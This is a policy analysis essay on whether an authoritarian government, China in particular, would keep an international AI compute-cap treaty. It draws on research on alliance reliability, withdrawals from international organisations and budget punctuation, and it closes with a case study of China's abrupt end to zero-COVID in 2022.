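# How stable an authoritarian government's commitments on AI safety would be

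## What a stable commitment is and the ways it can fail

An international AI safety agreement would be a set of promises between governments to limit or supervise the development of the most powerful AI systems. No treaty yet caps the training of such systems, though researchers have drafted several that would. A cap would mean little without China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that China's best models trail the American ones by about seven months. China has an authoritarian government, meaning that no free election can remove its leaders and no independent court or legislature binds them. Such a government can adopt a strict rule quickly and drop it just as quickly. The other parties therefore have to judge how long it would keep its promise and how much warning they would get before it stopped.

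*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, usually measured in operations, or FLOP. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The parties would meet for a review every three years, and a party that wanted to leave would have to give the others twelve months' notice.

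Suppose a one-party state signs an AI safety treaty and complies for three years. It sets up an agency, moves its AI chips into monitored buildings and lets foreign inspectors in. Then, a few weeks before the first review conference, its leader changes course. Perhaps a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips to catch up, or economic growth is slowing and advisers have promised that larger models will revive it. The leader doesn't need a vote in parliament, and no court will hear a challenge. The consequences for the other parties depend on how the leader changes course and on what kind of one-party state it is.

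### Kinds of authoritarian rule

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogues 280 authoritarian regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as authoritarian if its leader took power undemocratically, if an elected government changed the rules to limit competition, or if the army kept popular parties off the ballot or dictated policy in important areas. The world now has 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of its people live under autocratic rule, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026), which summarises the yearly ratings of the Swedish research institute V-Dem.

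In 1999 Barbara Geddes proposed a classification of authoritarian regimes that much later work has used. Under single-party rule, a party organisation controls policy and access to high office, and can sometimes constrain the leader. Under military rule, an officer governs but other officers keep that officer in check. Under personalist rule, one person, who may or may not be a military officer, controls both policy and appointments.

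Constitutions are a poor guide to whether other officials can constrain a leader. The same party ruled the Soviet Union under both Stalin and Khrushchev, but Stalin could imprison or kill officials at will, while Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the secret police's support (Weeks 2008, *Autocratic Audience Costs*). The Communist Party also runs the state in China, but since the legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, outsiders have found it harder to judge whether the party could still replace Xi Jinping.

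Weeks follows the political scientist Michael Herb in separating monarchies, such as Saudi Arabia's, into those in which the ruling family can replace the king and those in which the king rules alone, much like a personalist dictator. Restraints on leaders also vary among democracies and over time. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, the American score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025.

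### Statements, rules and treaties

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the actor worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Governments would lose a good deal more by breaking some of their promises on AI than others.

A government that breaks a public statement, such as a speech or a joint declaration, risks mainly embarrassment. A domestic rule, such as a licensing law for large training runs, has officials and penalties to enforce it, and firms plan around it. But it promises nothing to other states, and the government that wrote it can rewrite it. A treaty is a promise to other states under international law, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) limits how a party can leave. A party may withdraw as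 the treaty provides or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 lets a party invoke changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks an outside state's realistic chance of building more advanced AI could meet this test. The leader in the scenario might then have a respectable legal argument for withdrawing, even from a treaty with no exit clause.

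No police force enforces any of this law. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason parties comply, unless they build a way to switch off each other's chips. A treaty is more useful than a speech mostly because it specifies what counts as a violation, who may inspect, and how much notice a party must give before leaving.

### Four ways to fail

In an *abrupt reversal*, the top leadership openly changes policy within days or weeks, with little or no notice. The leader could, for example, announce that the cap no longer applies. A handful of people decide, and foreign governments find out from the announcement or when guards turn their inspectors away. A withdrawal that honours the twelve-month notice period is much milder. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the departing state would spend that year giving up or disabling its large chip clusters under foreign supervision, which a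 leader who wants to race would skip. Critics of AI agreements have long worried about sudden defection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats it as a design problem and considers which type of agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning the race.

*Suspension* means stopping some or all duties without formally leaving. For example, the government might send inspectors home temporarily or stop reporting where its chips are. The top leadership makes this decision too, and it may name a grievance and its conditions for resuming. Outsiders can see which duties have stopped, but if inspection is one of them, they can no longer see much else and may not know whether the state is still under the cap.

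In a *secret breach* the leadership orders or approves a violation while publicly claiming to comply. Outsiders see nothing wrong at first, because the declarations arrive on time and the declared sites are in order. Any evidence comes from satellites, intercepted messages or someone who talks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden facilities become much harder to find as they shrink, because they look like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could let small clusters, working together, do the job of a large one.

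In a *lapse in enforcement*, firms or local officials break the rule without orders from the leadership, which fails to stop them. This could easily happen under the draft treaty, which requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices. A mid-sized company could own that much, and a provincial government that wants a local AI industry could ignore the violations. Outsiders would see scattered violations and a central government that condemns them. An exposed secret breach can look much the same, because a leadership caught cheating can blame a rogue company. A better clue is whether the government then opens the site, punishes anyone and closes the gap.

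Authoritarian governments often respond to lapses with *campaign-style enforcement*, a short, intense drive in which many agencies target one kind of violation outside routine procedure, before attention moves on. Ben Hillman, a scholar of Chinese politics, describes such drives as a common way for authoritarian regimes to sustain their rule. Typically, the central authorities suddenly provide money and staff, and agencies that normally squabble work together. Officials usually get short-term targets, such as doubling the number of inspections, and the national media publicise the drive, partly so that citizens will report offenders. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist, reports that a recent Chinese campaign against organised crime involved almost thirty departments, compared with about a dozen in earlier ones.

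A foreign partner would have trouble interpreting the results of an enforcement campaign. A campaign shows that the leadership can enforce a rule when it wants to, and some scholars see campaigns as a sensible way to break deadlocks between agencies. But firms that have lived through several learn to shut down, wait and start again, as polluters in China have done. Inspectors who arrived during a campaign would record compliance that might not outlast it.

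### Reasons to expect more or less stability

The most general argument for expecting trouble concerns *veto players*, the people or bodies who must consent to a change of policy. Tsebelis (1995) argued in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their views diverge, and as each becomes more united internally. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing policy, so adding a veto player can shrink the set of proposals that can pass but never enlarge it. (Tsebelis acknowledges that Montesquieu and Madison had the basic idea.) A personalist ruler faces no other veto player, and a disciplined ruling party counts as only one.

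However, Tsebelis claims in *Veto Players* (2002) only that a single veto player *may* produce instability, whereas many will produce stability. A ruler who is content with the compute cap can leave it in place for decades. Tsebelis also counts only one veto player in Britain and in Greece, so the number of veto players does not neatly separate democracies from dictatorships.

A related worry is that an authoritarian government has no independent courts to hold it to its commitments. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government free to revise its plans will often have reason to abandon a promise once others have acted on it. Douglass North argued in 1990 that businesses invest more confidently where strong, independent bodies hold the state to its word. Yet Chinese and foreign firms have kept investing in China without that protection. One explanation is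 that Beijing for years rewarded local officials for growth above everything else, so officials left investors alone partly out of habit and self-interest, even without courts to make them. A compute cap could in principle get similar support, but only if officials' careers came to depend on it.

*Audience costs* are the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public promise. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, introduced the idea to explain why, in military crises, public threats are more credible than private ones. Fearon thought democracies had an advantage in making such threats credible. Weeks replied that party bosses and generals can punish a leader too, provided that they can coordinate, that they think worse of a leader who backs down, and that foreigners can see the leader is at risk. Coordination is the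 difficult part because anyone who moves against the leader alone is likely to end up in prison, and few will take that risk where the leader personally controls the secret police and appointments. Weeks therefore expects real audience costs in stable single-party and military regimes and hardly any in personalist ones. In a new or unstable regime the costs may exist, but foreigners cannot see them, so they do not make the leader's commitments more credible.

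Fearon's model fits AI promises only loosely, because it concerns threats and because a politburo that never liked a promised cap on AI would hardly punish a leader for dropping it. Even for threats, crises since 1945 offer few clear examples of such punishment, partly because domestic audiences seem to care more about the substance of a policy than about consistency.

A dictator's longer time in office can make commitments more stable. An elected leader can lose a scheduled election to an opponent who campaigned against the treaty. A dictator who expects to rule for another fifteen years also expects to face the consequences of breaking a promise, a restraint that Robert Axelrod called the shadow of the future in 1984. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) similarly argues that a dictator's promises to allies become believable when a ruling party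 controls access to office and can be expected to last. But those allies can mount a coup if the dictator cheats them, a remedy that foreign governments usually lack.

Authoritarian leaders also don't stay in power long enough for the argument to hold. Geddes and colleagues estimate that leaders are ousted after about seven years on average, which is half the average life of a regime and less than two full terms of an American president. The regime survives the leader's fall about half the time, and a successor from the same inner circle may or may not then keep the policy.

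Institutions may matter less than all these theories imply. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, conclude that how reliable military allies are depends on geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege, rather than on domestic institutions.

### The yearly chance of failure and the warning given

If a commitment has the same chance *p* of failing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 10% a year, it is about 35%.

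| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 3 years | Chance of lasting 10 years | Even odds of failure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 34 years |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 14 years |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 7 years |
| 13% | 66% | 25% | 5 years |

The top and bottom rows match the rates at which monarchies and military regimes collapse, according to Geddes and colleagues. These rates give a sense of scale, but they are not estimates for treaties, because a commitment can end while the regime survives or carry over to a new regime.

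Three years of good behaviour are weak evidence that a government's commitment is stable. A government with a 10% yearly chance of failure would reach the first review conference, after three years, 73% of the time, and one with half that yearly chance would do so 86% of the time, so the other parties could not easily tell the two apart. The risk of collapse also rises with the number of parties a treaty depends on. If a treaty collapses when either of two great powers leaves, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, it has only about a 36% chance of lasting a decade. These figures assume that the risk is the same every year, but real risks probably cluster around successions, wars and technical breakthroughs.

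A government's yearly chance of leaving an agreement doesn't show how much warning the other parties would get. Suppose they would need six months to restart their own AI programmes. A government with a 10% yearly chance of leaving never gets a head start if it can be trusted to give twelve months' notice and comply until the notice expires. A government with a 5% yearly chance of leaving, but which would give no warning, has about a 40% chance over ten years of getting a six-month lead, so its commitment is less safe to rely on even though it is likely to last longer.

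Much therefore depends on the notice period, the time a treaty requires between a party announcing its withdrawal and being free of its duties. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve months. Finke recommends four, roughly the fastest construction time so far for a frontier data centre. Four months would leave the parties in this example two months short. Neither period protects against a secret breach, because the violation begins before the other parties know there is anything to respond to.

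## What studies of many governments find about broken commitments and sudden change

Any estimate of how long an authoritarian government would keep an AI treaty must rely on evidence from other areas. Political scientists have studied how often military allies honour their promises, which governments quit international organisations, and how abruptly governments change their budgets.

### Allies in wartime

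Military alliances, like a cap on AI development, require each party to rely on a promise that the other may badly want to break when it matters most. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, studied alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states kept them about 75% of the time. Leeds reasoned that alliances are burdensome, so leaders mostly form ones they intend to honour. Leeds therefore expected violations to come from states that lose little by breaking their word, or from states whose circumstances have changed since they signed, and the data fitted both ideas. Nondemocracies and major powers broke more commitments, and so did states whose power or way of making policy had changed. China is both a nondemocracy and a major power, while the United States is only a major power.

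The 75% is a high estimate. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of 50%. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, found a rate of about two-thirds over two centuries and showed that it depends a lot on definitions and coding rules. They also found that allies have been less reliable since 1945, especially in alliances of more than two states, though a few closely related cases account for the low rate in those larger alliances.

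Governments also end alliances early without any war. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied two-party alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that a nondemocracy became more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader came to power with the support of different domestic interests, while such changes made no difference in democracies. Iran's 1979 revolution, after which the country left its Western-backed alliance, is an extreme example of such a change.

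This suggests that foreign partners should worry most about successions that bring a different group to power. A handover within China's Communist Party might not do that. But the finding doesn't help predict whether a sitting leader will change course while keeping the same supporters, as in the scenario at the start.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, came to the opposite conclusion about democracies. They argued that elected governments change regularly, and that well-organised interest groups can capture policy while most voters pay little attention. They also argued that long-lasting alliances don't prove that the members are reliable, because the states that gain most from a formal promise may be those whose informal promises are least believable. They therefore measured whether allies intervened in wars, and found democracies less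 reliable. Both results could be true, because a democracy might leave an alliance in force for decades and still fail to send troops. Similarly, a party to an AI treaty might never withdraw but let its enforcement agency run short of staff.

Democracies can draft treaties in ways that partly make up for their changes of government. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, compared defence pacts, which commit future leaders to close military cooperation, with consultation pacts, which leave them more discretion. In data from 1945 to 2003, governments were more likely to choose a defence pact when they expected to lose power soon and their likely successors had different views of the alliance, provided that the drawbacks of binding them weren't too great. Some of the reliability that scholars credit to democracy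 may therefore come from how democracies word their treaties.

Democracies' apparent reliability as allies may also come from geography. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, point out that democracies cluster in peaceful regions, above all Western Europe, where few alliances face a serious test. Peace may also help produce democracies, since a state under no threat can spend less on its army and has less reason to concentrate power. When they modelled regime type and surrounding threats together, using alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001, the threats explained which alliances failed. Democracies have abandoned allies too, as France did with Czechoslovakia in 1938.

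If these studies are right, the parties to an AI treaty should worry more about the rivalry between the United States and China than about China's form of government, and that rivalry would put pressure on both sides.

All these figures describe promises that governments chose to make. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017), in *No False Promises*, found that policymakers become less willing to join an agreement as the prospect of breaking it rises, and that the more patient among them are especially wary. The promises most likely to be broken therefore tend not to enter the data. A government that signed a compute cap under heavy foreign pressure, or in the hope of slowing a rival, could well be less reliable than the average ally. It would also be tempted far more often, because an ally has to decide whether to honour its promise when a war breaks out, while a government under a cap has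 to decide again whenever a larger training run looks worthwhile.

### Which dictators keep their agreements

Most of these studies group all authoritarian governments together. Weeks's theory, described earlier, predicts that leaders who answer to a party or a group of officers should make more credible promises than personalist rulers. *Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) tested a similar idea on international treaties and found that civilian personalist dictators ("bosses") sign more agreements than democracies do but comply with fewer of them. Other kinds of autocracy differed from democracies slightly or not at all.

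Chyzh also found that governments of every kind are more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it. Some of the broken treaties in a boss's record may therefore have failed because the other government didn't comply. With an AI treaty, governments that expect a personalist partner to cheat may prepare to cheat too, which could make the expectation self-fulfilling.

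The evidence on conflict points the same way, though less directly, because two states can avoid war and still ignore many treaties. The doctoral dissertation *Credible Autocracies* reports that pairs of regimes dominated by a ruling party come into conflict about as often as pairs of democracies do.

If the Chinese Communist Party can still restrain its leader, Chyzh's results give little reason to expect worse compliance from China than from a democracy. If it can't, China belongs with the bosses, and its readiness to sign would be poor evidence that it intends to comply.

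### Leaving international organisations

Withdrawals from international organisations resemble treaty exits more than wartime betrayals do, and there are more of them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They found that governments mostly leave as a last attempt to win changes, after bargaining inside the organisation has failed. Governments are most likely to leave when their preferences have drifted away from other members' or when they are losing power relative to others. A rising power has more reason to wait, because it will be able to bargain harder later. By that logic, the party most likely to leave an AI treaty is the one that thinks its position is getting worse.

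By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organisations. Most organisations also have a waiting period of six months to a year, which gives a government time to change its mind. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that do leave eventually come back, but this is less reassuring for AI because a state could train a forbidden model while it was away.

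Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, analysed 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. Their data cover more than 162,000 membership-years (one state's membership of one organisation for one year), so about one membership in 860 ended each year, a far lower rate than any in the table above. But many organisations require very little of their members, so states have little to gain by leaving. The International Lead and Zinc Study Group is one example, although in January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave it and 65 other bodies.

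Scholars disagree about whether democracies leave international organisations more often. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that they do, especially when an organisation has power over its members. They studied two forms of power: binding decisions by majority vote, which a single government can't block, and independent secretariats that can monitor members, settle disputes or enforce rules. With other factors at their average values, withdrawal was more than twice as likely with binding majority votes, and almost four times as likely with the strongest secretariats, as when members had delegated nothing. Both effects were larger for more democratic states, and for the least democratic states neither was clearly different from zero. The proposed explanation is that elected leaders lose votes over decisions imposed from abroad, while autocrats can ignore most complaints.

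An AI treaty with an inspectorate would be this sort of organisation. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested in several ways whether an organisation's authority is linked to withdrawal and found no systematic link. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) also found no general link between democracy and leaving. It used membership records from 1816 to 2023 and found that in most periods, countries that became more democratic did not leave more organisations in the same year.

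The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Fairley and colleagues followed changes within countries, while Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild compared more and less democratic states and accounted for each organisation's design. None of the three studies found that autocracies are more likely to leave.

That offers some reassurance, but a government can stay in an organisation and ignore its rules. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild point out that an autocrat may gain from staying in a body whose aims the regime doesn't share, because membership signals good intentions to critics at home and abroad. Counts of withdrawals also don't include secret breaches, and a government planning one has good reason to remain a member.

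In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's main model, the odds that a state would leave an international organisation were about 20 times higher if the organisation's biggest economy had left the year before. After Britain quit the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states followed within five years, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report. Authoritarian blocs have also left together, as when the Soviet Union and other Eastern European states quit several global bodies, including the World Health Organization, between 1949 and 1952. If the United States or China abandoned an AI treaty, the smaller parties might soon leave too.

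### Why suppressed bad news can produce sudden change

Alliance and membership records show whether a government kept a commitment, but not much about how abruptly it changes policy in general. To study that, political scientists use punctuated equilibrium, a theory Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put forward in 1993. Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. The others get worse until one becomes urgent, and then the government makes years of missed adjustments at once. Policy therefore hardly changes for long periods, with occasional large shifts.

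Budgets are a convenient place to look for this pattern because they put a number on each policy area every year. Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, used the spending of Chinese regional governments from 1995 to 2012. For each of 28 categories, such as education or environmental protection, they worked out its share of the regional budget and the percentage change in that share from one year to the next:

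*d* = 100 × (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁) / *p*ₜ₋₁

Here *p*ₜ is the category's share in year *t*. If education goes from 15% of the budget to 16.5%, *d* is 10. They then pooled a region's changes and measured the shape of the distribution with L-kurtosis, which runs from 0 to 1 in data like these. A higher value means a stronger pattern of long periods with little change, broken by large jumps.

L-kurtosis is calculated by drawing four of the yearly changes at random and subtracting three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the largest and the smallest. The average result over many draws is then divided by twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random. L-kurtosis is zero if the changes are spread evenly over a range, and 0.123 if they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). It approaches 1 if nearly all changes are tiny and a few are enormous, because the middle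 gap almost disappears.

Suppose that each year, every category in a government's budget either keeps the same share or jumps by a fixed amount, up or down with equal odds. If 30% of categories jump each year, L-kurtosis is about 0.36. If 20% jump, it is 0.55, and if only 5% jump, it is 0.88. A high score can therefore go with fewer changes, as long as they are large compared with the usual ones.

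National budgets in the democracies that Chan and Zhao used for comparison score between 0.37, for Britain, and 0.54, for the United States. The Chinese regions average 0.87. Guangdong, the lowest, scores 0.66, and three regions reach 0.99. (Chan and Zhao give the number of regions as 28, though their table lists 27.)

The result is surprising if obstruction causes sudden policy changes. Earlier work on democracies attributed such changes to veto players and other checks, which block small adjustments until pressure builds up, and American budgets do jump more than British ones. By that reasoning, a Chinese leadership should adjust policy more smoothly because it faces much less obstruction.

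Chan and Zhao attribute the difference to information. Local officials' careers depend on meeting the party's targets, so they have good reason to report that current policy is working. Censorship keeps journalists and opponents from correcting them. Leaders can order investigations into problems they already know about, but that won't reveal the ones they aren't looking for. China's petition system handles more than ten million complaints a year, but officials often make complaining difficult or risky. Leaders may therefore learn of a problem only when it threatens the regime. They then act quickly, with no effective opposition to moderate their response. In a democracy, the groups that obstruct change also keep pointing out problems.

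If this explanation is right, regions with more signs of unrest should make smaller and more frequent adjustments. Chan and Zhao used labour disputes per person as their sign of unrest, because Chinese leaders take workers' protests seriously. Regions with more disputes tended to have lower L-kurtosis. The rank correlation was −0.276, so if you picked two regions at random, the one with more disputes would have the lower L-kurtosis about 64% of the time. The link is weak and may have other explanations. Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang are all rich, industrial provinces with many disputes, and their budgets may be steadier for reasons unrelated to what leaders hear.

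The argument applies fairly naturally to an AI treaty. Officials who enforced a compute cap would have reasons to tell the leader that it was effective and did little economic harm. If it was actually holding back important industries, the leader might find out years late and drop the cap outright, whereas an earlier warning might have led to a request for a higher limit. China's abrupt end to its zero-COVID policy in December 2022 looks, from outside, like a change of this kind. The same delay could also make a leader who had dismissed the dangers of AI impose a very strict rule overnight. L-kurtosis ignores the direction of a jump, so a sudden doubling of AI safety funding would raise the score just as a sudden cut would.

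### How large the difference is

In *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) tested the two explanations against each other in four countries. Budgets should be smoother under authoritarian rule if checks and balances cause the jumps, and smoother under democracy if poor information does. The researchers compared freer and less free periods within each country, which holds much of its culture and history constant. They classified the periods using ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation, except in Malta, where they compared British colonial rule with home rule and with the recent democratic period.

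| Country | Less free period | L-kurtosis | Freer period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–2006, 2010–2014 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–1972, 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–1978 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–1985, 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–2010 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 1827–1921 | 0.652 | 1922–1936 | 0.569 |
| Malta | 1827–1921 | 0.652 | 2001–2011 | 0.483 |

The differences between freer and less free periods all favour the information explanation, but they are modest. Differences between countries are larger. Turkey's budget jumped more in its free years than Russia's did in its unfree ones, so knowing the country may tell you more than knowing whether it is a democracy. Russia's freer periods and the less free periods in Turkey and Brazil are all rated "partly free", so only Russia supplies years of fully authoritarian rule by this measure. On ordinary kurtosis, which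 a few extreme values can change a lot, Brazil's budget was more erratic in its freer period.

Hong Kong gives some further support. According to earlier work that Chan and Zhao cite, its score fell from 0.713 before 1985 to 0.49 between 1985 and 2007, after reforms made its government more open. Even so, the mean for mainland regions is well above Hong Kong's earlier score and every figure in the table.

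Changes in the budget categories may explain part of that gap. If a finance ministry splits one category into two, the figures can show a huge cut that never happened. Baumgartner and colleagues left out changes that might reflect a new definition. Chan and Zhao considered Chinese reporting fairly consistent over their period, and their robustness test removed only changes to very small budgets. But China overhauled its spending categories in 2007, in the middle of their data. Their summary also gives "general public services" an average share of 4.3% and a minimum of 6.0%, which is possible only if the average includes years when the category was missing.

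A single overhaul could raise the score a great deal. The data contain 17 year-to-year changes, so one year of artificial jumps would make up about 6% of the total. That would be enough to give the invented government above a score of 0.85 with no real policy changes. The effect on the Chinese figures would be smaller, because real budgets also move in ordinary years. A nationwide overhaul also could not easily explain why Guangdong scores so much lower than Tibet. The evidence that authoritarian budgets jump more is reasonably good, but 0.87 is probably too high for China.

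Chinese legislation seems to change more gradually. In *Punctuated equilibrium in China*, Van den Dool used software to measure how much the text changed each time China's legislature amended a national law between 1954 and 2016. Most amendments were small, and only a few laws changed drastically. This pattern is consistent with punctuated equilibrium theory, which predicts many small changes and a few large ones, but it is evidence against the idea that Chinese policy usually changes abruptly. However, the legislature is only one source of Chinese policy. A party directive or ministry order can change what officials do without any change to the law.

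Van den Dool also found that the longer a law had gone unchanged, the more likely its next amendment was to be large, while laws with many amendments tended to change in small steps. A foreign government might therefore have less reason to fear a large change in a Chinese AI law that the legislature revised every few years than in one it had left unchanged for fifteen.

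## The end of China's zero-COVID policy in 2022

China's best-documented abrupt reversal of recent years came in December 2022, when the government dropped the pandemic controls it had enforced for almost three years. Its "zero-COVID" policy aimed to stamp out every outbreak rather than slow it down. Local governments tested whole cities, traced infected people's contacts and their contacts' contacts, sent people to quarantine centres and locked down neighbourhoods. The policy began when the authorities closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and it kept the country largely free of the virus for about two years. The Communist Party presented this as proof that its system was better than Western democracy, and Xi Jinping took much of the credit.

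### Why the policy lasted through 2022

The Omicron variant, which emerged in late 2021, spread so easily that outbreaks became far harder to stop. Some Chinese experts saw early on that the policy could not last. The Associated Press's *Ignoring experts, China’s sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* describes a plan of more than 100 pages that a committee of public health experts gave the cabinet in March 2022. The committee wanted to vaccinate more people, add intensive care beds, stockpile antiviral drugs and test looser rules on the island of Hainan. But the virus was already spreading in Shanghai. Xi had the city locked down, and talk of reopening stopped. Officials had expected the lockdown to last eight days, but it lasted two months.

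Xi then made the policy very hard to question. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, examined Xi's speeches that year to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. In May Xi told the committee that the policy followed from the party's nature and principles, and called for a struggle against anyone who doubted it. After that, Pei argues, a local official who ordered extra fever medicine or hospital beds risked looking disloyal. Scientists who petitioned for preparations to begin were told to keep quiet until after the party congress in October. The cabinet had the experts' plan in March, so the theory that censorship delays policy change by keeping leaders ignorant fits only in part.

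Xi's personal commitment to the zero-COVID policy prolonged it and meant that hardly anyone prepared for its end.

### From the party congress to the reopening

The congress opened on 16 October. Xi told the delegates that the party had "tenaciously pursued a dynamic zero-Covid policy", according to the Communist Party of China's *20th Party Congress Report* (2023). Xi won a third term and filled the leadership with loyalists.

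Before the end of the month, officials were discussing how to end the policy. *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* (Zhu, Yew and Tham, 2023) reports that Wang Huning, a member of the Standing Committee, called medical experts and senior officials to a closed meeting and repeatedly asked how many people would die in the worst case. Officials then drew up plans for a gradual reopening, though accounts differ on whether it was meant to start or finish in March 2023.

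On 11 November the government published 20 measures that eased the rules. They cut quarantine for close contacts and foreign arrivals from ten days to eight, ended the tracing of contacts' contacts and shrank the areas that officials could lock down. Cases climbed, and Xi wavered. While travelling in Southeast Asia in mid-November, Xi ordered officials to carry out zero-COVID "unswervingly", and some cities tightened their controls again. Li Qiang, a long-time ally who had just become the party's second-ranking leader, resisted pressure from Xi to slow the reopening. (This account of the leaders' disagreement comes from anonymous sources.)

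On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed COVID controls for the deaths, though the authorities denied that the building was under lockdown. Protests followed that weekend in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper and a few called on Xi to resign. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton 2023) counts protests in 21 provinces and on more than 200 campuses.

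Pei thinks Xi decided on Sunday 27 November to end the policy, at a Standing Committee meeting that the party never announced. The evidence is indirect. That morning's *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, carried a front-page commentary promising to maintain zero-COVID, under a pen name the paper reserves for the leadership's most authoritative messages. The next day's commentary under the same name did not mention zero-COVID.

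On 7 December the health authorities published ten measures that ended most testing requirements, compulsory stays in quarantine centres and the use of health codes to track people's movements. "None of us expected the 180-degree turn," a government adviser told the Associated Press. A former official at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention said that even three days' notice would have helped. On 26 December the government announced that it would also stop quarantining arrivals from abroad, and it did so on 8 January 2023.

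### What ended it

By the autumn of 2022 local governments could barely pay for the controls. Pei points out that they receive 55% of China's public revenue but do about 86% of the spending. Their income from land sales and related sources fell by almost 27% in the first eight months of the year. Pei estimates that zero-COVID added about $33 billion to health spending in 2022, most of which probably fell on local budgets. One official, who ran a Beijing sub-district of more than 100,000 people, told Zhu and colleagues that the sub-district had run out of money for testing companies and security guards and could no longer enforce the policy. In such places, enforcement lapsed before the abrupt reversal.

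The wider economy was suffering too. Zheng's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* reports that the bank Nomura estimated that over a fifth of China's GDP was under lockdown in November, more than double October's share. Zheng's sources say that regional leaders, including those of Shanghai and Guangdong, urged the party to reconsider the policy.

Scholars disagree about how much the protests mattered. The Asia Society's *China's Political-Economy, Foreign and Security Policy* (2023) credits them with the U-turn. The Diplomat's *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) argues that the easing had begun two weeks earlier, so the protests at most sped it up. Pei considers the economic damage and the failure to contain Omicron the main causes, and adds that Xi had less reason to keep the policy once the congress was over. Pei thinks the protests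 turned a gradual exit into a sudden one, and Thornton also thinks they mainly affected the timing.

*China's Changing COVID-19 Policies* (Xu, 2023) rejects most of these explanations. Xu argues that the protests were small and scattered, that the economy had done fairly well under the same policy in 2020 and 2021, and that a power struggle is unlikely because Li is Xi's ally. Xu thinks that officials and business owners withdrew their support during 2022, followed by workers and urban protesters, and that the elite had probably agreed to drop the policy long before the congress.

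Xu's point about the economy seems weak, because Omicron made the same policy much more expensive. Economic growth fell from 4.8% in the first quarter of 2022 to almost zero in the second.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating why the policy ended and why it ended in December as one question. Even without the protests, costs and Omicron would probably have ended the policy during 2023. The protests best explain why the government did not spend months preparing first.

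### Preparations and deaths

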